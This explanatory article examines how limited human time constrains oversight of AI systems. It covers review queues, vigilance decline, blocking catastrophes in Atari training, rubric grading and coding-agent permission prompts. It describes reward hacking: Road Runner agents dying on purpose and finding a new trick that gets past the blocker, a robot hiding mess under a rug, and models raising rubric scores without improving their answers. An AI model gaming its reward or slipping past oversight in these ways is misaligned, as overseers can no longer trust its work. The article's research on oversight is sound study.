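# Limited human time and attention in the oversight of AI systems

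## Why human time and attention limit oversight

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check what the system does or produces and have the power to correct or stop it. For example, a radiologist confirms or overrules scan-reading software, and a programmer approves a coding assistant's commands. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor the system and intervene when its output or use creates a risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

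Testing before release cannot replace human oversight, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. An overseer therefore has to judge at least some of those actions while the agent is running. Oversight capacity, the number of checks of a stated quality that a person or team can make per hour, is limited and grows far more slowly than the output of the systems they oversee.

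### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

An overseer can step in before, during or after an action. With approval beforehand, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Coding agents do this with permission prompts, which ask the user to approve one action at a time. In theory this protection is strong, because a dangerous action gets through only if someone approves it by mistake, but reviewing harmless actions also takes the overseer's time.

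In monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. The overseer does not have to decide on every step, but must notice a bad one. Many organisations therefore add escalation, in which the system or an automatic check refers selected decisions to a person. The rule that selects them can miss a dangerous action and let it through, or raise a false alarm and stop or escalate a safe one.

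Review happens after the work is finished, so the reviewer can choose when to read, take a sample and read slowly, but can prevent only harm that has not happened yet. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs before they do damage, and slower kinds, which use data from days or weeks to prevent the next failure.

### Lost time and permanent effects

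The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay on organisations that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce and somebody has to allocate it. An AI agent produces a great deal of information. Mitchell and colleagues list its reasoning text, the tools it selects, the inputs it passes to them, its plans and its exchanges with other modules, all generated faster than a user can review them. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that a person may be able to follow one agent in detail, but someone supervising hundreds has to decide which ones deserve scrutiny. In practice, the overseer has an attention budget, a fixed amount of time for checks over some period, and the workflow has to divide it.

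The word "irreversible" has two senses here. Overseer time is irreversible because nobody can store or recover it. A reviewer with an idle hour on Monday cannot save it for Tuesday's rush, and ten minutes spent on a harmless request are gone when a dangerous one arrives. An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effect, or when undoing it would be far harder than preventing it. Examples are deleting a database that has no backup, publishing private records and carrying out a lethal strike. Overseer time is lost even when an action can be undone. For example, someone can correct a wrong label in a training set next week but cannot recover the hour that went into it.

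Sorting actions by reversibility makes more sense than sorting whole systems. *SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, gives the example of a customer-service assistant that answers routine questions and handles credit decisions in the same conversation. Only the credit decisions call for strict limits and human rulings. An overseer who gives the routine answers the same care has less time for the credit decisions.

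### The arithmetic of a queue of checks

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, states the basic constraint as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. If 45 requests arrive in an hour and each needs 90 seconds of review, the reviews take 67.5 minutes, which is more than one person can do in that hour.

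An overseer must stay under the limit to answer quickly, but requests can still wait because they arrive in clumps and some take longer than others. The simplest model of this is a queue with one overseer. Requests arrive at random (a Poisson process) at an average rate of a per hour, and checks take random lengths of time (exponentially distributed) that allow m checks per hour on average. As long as a is smaller than m, the mean time from a request's arrival to the finished decision is 1/(m − a) hours.

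If m = 40 checks an hour, each check takes 90 seconds. At 30 arrivals an hour, a new request finds an average of three others ahead of it, so the mean time to an answer is four checks, or 6 minutes. At 38 arrivals an hour, about a quarter more, it finds an average of nineteen ahead and the mean time is 30 minutes, five times as long. At 45 an hour there is no stable mean, because the backlog grows by 5 requests every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 40 requests are waiting, which is an hour's work.

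Overseers can answer requests faster if they share a queue. *SARC* uses the version of the model with several overseers, in which two people who share one queue of 76 requests an hour answer in about 15 minutes on average, compared with 30 if each keeps a separate queue of 38. Delays grow when some requests take much longer to handle than others. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model the review of AI output with a more general formula, in which the waiting time also grows with the spread of service times. They are concerned with AI drafts that usually need a quick look but occasionally slip through with an error that later takes hours to repair. If the variance of service times is four times as large as in the simple model, the mean time to answer a request at 30 arrivals an hour rises from 6 minutes to almost 13, with the same number of requests and the same average speed.

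Reviewers also work differently when their workload is heavy. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the first minutes of a review catch the most errors, that each further minute catches fewer, and that some errors survive any amount of reading. They derive that a reviewer who minimises total delay will, in a congested queue, let more low- and medium-risk outputs pass unread and spend less time on the rest. This result comes from a model, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites consistent evidence from patent offices. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, which are on average less likely to be valid.

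This is why the definition of capacity has to include quality. Suppose the overseer with 30 requests an hour starts approving each one after 30 seconds. The formula now gives a mean time of 40 seconds instead of 6 minutes, and a manager who tracks only speed will record an improvement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the system, and how many planted errors they catch. It also recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add people.

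### The intervention window

A correct decision prevents harm only if it comes in time. The intervention window is the time between the first moment a problem could be noticed and the moment its effect becomes permanent. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and each stage takes time. Oversight can therefore prevent a harm only when

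time to notice + time to decide + time to act < intervention window.

Time spent waiting in the queue counts towards the time to decide. The account of human control in *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) also requires that people be able to make informed choices within an adequate time.

If the overseer in the example has a window of 10 minutes, some requests will take too long even though the mean at 30 arrivals an hour is 6 minutes. In the simple queue, with requests handled in order of arrival, the share that takes longer than t hours is e^(−(m − a)t), which is 19% for 10 minutes. The last column of the table assumes that noticing the problem takes 2 minutes and carrying out the decision takes 1, which leaves 7 minutes for the queue and the check.

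| Requests per hour (m = 40) | Mean time to a decision | Too late, if all 10 minutes are available | Too late, if 7 minutes are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | about 2 minutes | 1% | 4% |
| 30 | 6 minutes | 19% | 31% |
| 38 | 30 minutes | 72% | 79% |
| 45 | grows without limit | nearly all, once the backlog builds up | nearly all, once the backlog builds up |

To answer 99% of requests within 10 minutes, this overseer can accept about 12 an hour and will be idle about 70% of the time. The idle time lets the overseer answer quickly when several requests arrive at once, though a manager may well see it as waste.

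*SARC* treats escalation as too slow once the expected wait exceeds the period in which someone can still easily undo the action. That test is too lenient, because on the figures above a fifth of the decisions can be late while the average wait is well within the limit. The paper also proposes a useful backstop of refusing any action that no overseer can rule on in time. In its procurement example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system denies it if no answer comes. A busy queue then blocks some sound orders, which is an annoyance, but approving unanswered orders by default would remove the check when the managers were busiest.

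The paper also proposes escalating earlier. It acknowledges elsewhere, however, that a more sensitive rule sends more requests to the overseer, and that near full load each extra request sharply lengthens the wait. Escalating earlier therefore helps only if it adds more time to the window than the extra requests add to the wait.

### Why an hour on watch is less than an hour of attention

Research on watchkeeping gives some reason to doubt the queue model's assumption that an overseer's fiftieth check is as good as the first. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and published his results in 1948. Air force observers watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial for two hours and had to report its rare jumps of two steps instead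 of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and the advice that followed was to limit such watches to 30 minutes.

Psychologists call this decline in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement Mackworth found. Urging the observer to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that an oversight policy needs to do more than tell people to stay alert.

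Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from background events (a loss of sensitivity) or may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Observers may also stop looking for a while, which produces data that resemble a mixture of both. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) add in *Beyond detection rate* that many of the usual tasks produce too few false alarms to separate the explanations reliably. The answer would matter for the design of oversight. Rest might help someone who has stopped looking, while someone who notices something odd but lets it pass may need an easier way to raise a doubt.

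Researchers also dispute whether the decrement exists outside the laboratory. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. Two experts read each woman's images independently. Their cancer detection rate stayed flat over as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which for most experts meant over two hours of reading. Over the same stretch, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the mean reading time fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. The experts had become more reluctant to recall women, but the recalls they avoided would mostly have been false alarms.

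A Norwegian screening study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, was slightly less reassuring. Over the first 100 cases, correct detections fell by 5% in relative terms and false recalls by 19%. Smaller field studies of radar operators and airport baggage screeners have conflicting results or find no effect. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create the decrement by making people keep watch under artificial conditions. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events over time in realistic conditions, and that studies of surveillance and military monitoring show similar declines.

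The type of work probably explains part of the conflict. The mammogram readers set their own pace, chose their own breaks and made a decision on every case, while the driver of an automated car mostly waits. An overseer who reviews finished items one by one is closer to the mammogram readers, and one who watches an agent run is closer to the driver. Difficulty also matters. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* reports an experiment in which people had to withhold a response to a rare signal. Accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.50 over four blocks of a demanding version and held steady, at 0.65 and 0.66, in an easier one. This evidence doesn't support a universal 30-minute limit or the assumption that a person can watch a quiet screen all afternoon without becoming less accurate.

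Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with less checking than it deserves, can weaken a check even in the first minute. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. They also discuss approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize approval requests less as they answer more of them. Some of this reduced checking is a sensible use of scarce time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, found that participants adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and often turned their attention elsewhere while it worked. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers skimmed and used an agent's plan as a stand-in for what it did, and it defends these habits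 as necessary adaptations.

A run of 200 harmless requests feels like proof of safety to the reviewer who checked them, but it is too short to show that dangerous requests are rare enough. At the usual 95% level of confidence, that record is still compatible with one dangerous request in every 67, or about one every 100 minutes at 40 checks an hour.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described a slower problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases the designers could not automate. Those cases need the most skill, but the operators now have less practice and a weaker sense of what the process is doing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to users of AI agents. Theirs is a position paper, and the evidence it cites on agents is early and partly self-reported,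 so the size of the effect is unknown.

Bainbridge's point also changes the queue calculation. Suppose an automatic filter removes the easy half of 38 requests an hour. The 19 hard requests that remain take 3 minutes each, so the overseer can complete only 20 an hour. The mean time to a decision is then 1/(20 − 19), or one hour, twice what it was before the filter. Counting the requests a filter removes is therefore of little use in judging how much it helps the overseer, unless someone also times the requests that remain.

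### The value of waiting

Delay has drawbacks, but it also has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and better information is still to come. Two papers from 1974 showed this, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on the development of natural land and the other by Claude Henry on investment. Someone who weighs only today's expected gains against today's expected losses will commit too readily, because that comparison leaves out the chance to learn something and choose differently.

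Suppose an agent asks to delete an old database. There is a 95% chance that nobody needs it, in which case deletion saves €1,000, and a 5% chance that somebody does, in which case deletion loses €10,000. Deleting now has an expected value of €950 − €500 = €450, so a reviewer who must choose between deleting now and never deleting should approve. But if a day's delay costs €100 and is certain to reveal whether anyone needs the data, waiting is worth €950 − €100 = €850. If there is also a backup that costs €200 to restore, deleting at once is worth €950 − €10 = €940, which is more than waiting.

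Foster proposes a matching rule for agents, that under uncertainty they should prefer reversible actions and need a stronger justification for irreversible ones. The calculation also gives the overseer a reason to use scarce approvals on deletions without a backup and leave most of the others for later review. But the delay has to produce information. If a request waits a day in an overloaded queue and then gets a 30-second glance, the delay still costs €100 and the overseer learns nothing from it.

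An overseer who waits before deciding also has to keep the options open. If an agent is already copying private files to a public server, letting it continue during the investigation makes the loss permanent. The overseer should first stop the agent, if the stop is easy to reverse, and then find out what happened.

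## Labelling an agent's mistakes during training

Much of the human oversight of an AI system takes place before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. It usually has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it. Mistakes are harmless in a video game, but a robot learning to work among people could injure someone on its first attempt. A person can prevent this by watching every action and blocking the dangerous ones, and in 2017 four researchers measured how much human time that takes.

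### A person who blocks and a program that takes over

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents to play three Atari games. Nothing in these games is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong they chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. A person could prevent each of these at the last moment without any skill at the game.

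For about the first four and a half hours, an overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each action and whether the overseer had blocked it. The researchers then trained an image classifier, which they called the blocker, to imitate those decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting false alarms to avoid misses. The blocker then replaced the overseer, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

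In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had first rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but had no blocker after the human phase, never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even an agent that had mastered the game attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 games, so the blocker had to stay in place.

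The method only partly succeeded in Road Runner. Agents tend to learn that they can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level than by moving on to the second. The first blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. The blocker presumably failed to stop this because the position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

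The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels on the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, then trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

### The cost of rare catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues also worked out what their method would cost elsewhere. The overseer's time is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations watched. Most observations are safe, so the total depends on how long the overseer has to wait for each catastrophe:

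human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, so the labelling took a little over four hours. It took so little time because a new agent kept trying the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that behaved this well from the start would take 110 days of continuous watching.

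Suppose a harder task needs 1,000 examples and the overseer takes 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the limit of human speed.

| Share of observations that are catastrophic | Observations to watch | Human time | Average time between catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | about 278 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | about 27,800 hours | 28 hours |

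The first row amounts to seven weeks of full-time work for one person, and the second to about 14 years. The second figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes that the overseer labels everything correctly. The vigilance decrement is most likely in this kind of work, where an overseer sees only one catastrophe in more than three eight-hour shifts.

Testing the blocker also requires examples. If it stops all of 120 new catastrophes, it could still miss up to one in 40, at the 95% confidence level. If it stops all of 1,000, that upper limit falls to about one in 330.

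The researchers extrapolated their results to Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which the player can fall off ledges. They estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. At the pace of the Pong overseer, watching them would take two and a half years without a break. The researchers concluded that their version of the method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments.

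"Trial without Error" suggests several ways to reduce the human time needed. An agent could seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulation, so that the overseer sees more of them per hour. The overseer could also take a break while the agent is far from danger, or the system could block any unfamiliar action and let a person judge it later. But the rule that decides when to call the overseer must recognise every new kind of catastrophe, and the blocker failed at much the same task in Road Runner.

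*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most robots that learn from human takeovers still need an operator to watch them, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its method gives all three jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup. Similarly, a classifier can approve a coding agent's commands in place of a person.

### Oversight as a budget

A year before the Atari experiment, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the general problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and called it scalable oversight. Their example was an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Developers therefore use signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, but the robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under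 a rug.

Amodei and colleagues framed the task as making the best use of limited oversight by combining a few time-consuming evaluations with many quick ones. In the version they studied most closely, the agent sees its true reward in only a small share of episodes, although the researchers judge it on all of them. The agent might also choose which episodes a person should evaluate. They also foresaw the difficulty with blocking risky actions, since an agent may explore too much or too fast for a person to check each one.

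Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how far a small budget could go. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how much a person would like a piece of behaviour. If the model assigns the clips total rewards of R1 and R2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

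e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2).

Two options with equal predicted rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward option to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The researchers adjusted the reward model to fit people's recorded choices, and the agent then learned from the model's predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

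Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, agents on simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for one game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and saw little benefit in reducing the number of labels much further.

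This method takes much less human time than blocking because people review only a sample of the agent's behaviour. A sample is enough to teach an agent what people generally prefer, but it is unlikely to include a rare catastrophe. If one clip in a million shows a catastrophe, there is about a 1% chance that one will appear among the 11,000 clips in 5,500 comparisons.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. As in the late failure in Road Runner, the overseer's early judgments did not cover what the agent did later.

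Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave "scalable oversight" a second meaning, the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Giving overseers more time does not help if they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. In the paper's experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions better than the assistant alone or people without it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which is about whether people still understand research done by AI, finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

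### From comparisons to written criteria

Human comparisons became a standard way to train chatbots, but every label still needs a person. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model judges which of two answers follows them better. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes such principles as a substitute for continuous human judgment, while *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls them a partial substitute. "Partial" is more accurate, because the researchers still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness.

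Developers can avoid both kinds of judgment when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. For open-ended work such as a legal memo, many researchers now use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one question. A second model, the grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the reward is the share of criteria met, so an answer that meets 15 out of 20 earns 0.75. Other versions give the criteria different weights and subtract points for faults.

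With a rubric, an expert spends time writing criteria instead of judging each answer. If a lawyer takes two hours to write 20 criteria for one question, and a model uses them to grade 1,000 answers during training, that works out to about 7 seconds of human time per answer, not much more than a comparison took in 2017. But the lawyer may never see any of those answers, whereas the people who made the comparisons looked at what the agent had done.

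Two hours is a realistic figure. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions, each of which took about two hours. OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature on people who train AI for a living, describes a project in which each worker wrote a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

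Checking criteria takes time too. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) mentions a test of AI research reports whose 9,430 criteria took experts more than 400 hours to review, or at least two and a half minutes each. Researchers can save some of this time by reusing work that experts have already done. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a collection that draws the criteria for its 21,400 questions from published survey articles.

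### The supply of expert hours

Mercor, a large company that recruits professionals to produce training data and evaluations for AI developers, advertises an average rate of $90 an hour and daily payments of more than $4 million. If all of that were hourly pay, it would buy about 44,000 hours of work a day, or about 36,000 at the $111 average that Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* quotes from another of the company's pages. These are rough estimates based on the company's own claims, and they include work other than labelling.

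Even so, the 27,800 hours of work in the example above would take Mercor's contractors less than a day and cost about $2.5 million. A large developer could afford that for one well-defined kind of catastrophe, though not for every kind.

Specialists are harder to find. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand for them is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has a commercial interest in describing them as scarce. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour. At the top rate, one hour costs eleven times as much as all the human labels for an Atari game did in 2017.

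Paid workers also don't always judge carefully. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that people who label data make mistakes when they are short of time or attention, and that knowledge workers were starting to pass their work to chatbots. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an anonymous contractor on another project says the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Hers is only one account, but such a rule rewards workers for spending less time checking.

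### What people miss when they no longer judge each case

An overseer who judges each case can object to something nobody expected. The people who watched the Atari games did not need to define a catastrophe, because they could block one when they saw it. Someone who writes a rubric has to think of the fault beforehand, and few people would have thought of a character waiting to die in the top right-hand corner. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the rubric score as a proxy for quality that a model in training may learn to raise without giving better answers.

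Rubrics also favour what is easy to specify. The guidelines for *LifeSearch* (2026), a test with 4,014 expert criteria, prioritise objective requirements and treat unavoidable matters of taste as optional. *RubricAtlas* (2026) checks whether a report contains the analyses an expert would include, but does not score whether its arguments are valid. This makes grading more consistent, but an expert reading the whole report would probably care most about whether the argument holds.

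Some evidence suggests that training follows the same pattern. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts averaging about seven expert-approved criteria each. The number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. Style may be easier to learn, so the result doesn't prove that the grader was at fault, but it does show that the average score can rise without facts improving as much as style.

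A single score can also hide a serious fault. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that adding up points can give the same reward to answers that meet different criteria. If all criteria count equally, an answer that leaves out a warning about a lethal drug interaction can score as well as one that leaves out a heading. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images accurately, addresses this by letting certain faults cancel the credit for everything else. But its grader receives only the answer and the criterion, not the image, so it relies on the criterion's writer having described the image correctly.

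Many teams spot-check the grader to see whether it is reliable. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared model graders with people on a sample, found them consistent enough, and removed experts from the rest of the process. Such a sample can show that a grader is usually right, but it is unlikely to reveal rare faults. If one answer in 10,000 has a dangerous fault that the grader misses, a random check of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, people would have to read about 30,000 answers, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Rare catastrophes therefore demand a lot of time from people who check a grader, much as they did from people who watched an agent play Pong.

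A mistake in a rubric also spreads further than a mistake in a label, because a badly written criterion affects every answer the grader scores with it, while a tired person who misjudges one comparison adds only one wrong label. But an expert can correct the criterion in one place, and the developer can then retrain the model.

To find such faults, reviewers should read some complete answers without the rubric. Many of these should come from the highest-scoring answers, because that is where exploits of the criteria will show up. Reviewers should also save some of their time for late in training. Anyone who checked only the first few hours would have missed the new trick in Road Runner, which appeared only after 16 million frames.

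## Permission prompts in coding agents

After an agent is deployed, its users take over much of its oversight. Programmers were among the first to do this, because coding agents edit project files and run commands on their computers. A single command can delete files, publish private code or alter a system that customers depend on, so many coding agents ask for permission before running one.

### How a coding agent asks

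According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). To get a failing test fixed, a user might have to approve the command that runs the test, the edit to the code, the installation of a missing package and a second run of the test. At each prompt, the user could approve the action, refuse it or tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar commands.

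Other products ask for approval at different points. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys and compares approval designs. Codex and Gemini CLI ask when the agent needs to go beyond limits already in place. Devin asks the user to approve a plan and later a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the project's code. Approving one plan takes much less time than approving fifty commands, but the user doesn't see the commands.

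*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases the user had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. Even a user who reads every command may not know what it will do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

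### Approval rates and workarounds

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval.

An approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless and useful, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97. Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts by reflex, but doesn't estimate how many they should have refused. The rejection rate for plans isn't directly comparable, since a user may reject a harmless plan in favor of a better approach. Still, people who reject two plans in five are probably reading them. Plans are written in ordinary language and arrive before the agent has done the work,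 when changing course is easy.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, the figure was 5% for rules that allow any shell command and 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost as much freedom. Some 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. A user who does this makes one decision instead of hundreds, before knowing what the agent will try to run.

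Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved without close review more often than those who did not, possibly because heavy users both hear about more incidents and answer more prompts. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

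This decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue, though fatigue may be only part of the cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may also come from habit or pressure to deliver. It warns against interpreting such approvals as growing trust in the agent. A product that offers broader permissions in response to a hundred quick approvals may be built on that mistaken interpretation.

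### Interrupting instead of approving

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how such supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose over the same range, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

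Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise slight and points out that experienced users still leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

The figures also fit a less reassuring explanation. Users who have switched prompts off can no longer refuse a bad step at the prompt and have to interrupt instead, so interruptions could rise even if total attention fell. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

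Users also have to interrupt an agent early enough to prevent harm. The median agent turn lasts about 45 seconds, which gives an attentive user time to stop a misguided edit, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it.

The same study suggests that few actions need this much attention. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. If agents asked permission only for those actions, a person would review one action in 125. However, Claude classified the actions, often without knowing whether they were real or part of a test. A system that relied on this distinction would also have to recognise irreversible actions before they happened.

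Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells these agents, but its case is reasonable given the approval data. However, the data don't show that users who stop approving each action monitor the agents well enough to compensate.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

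Measuring what people miss requires showing them a command they should refuse. Anthropic did this in the experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model, a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

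The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

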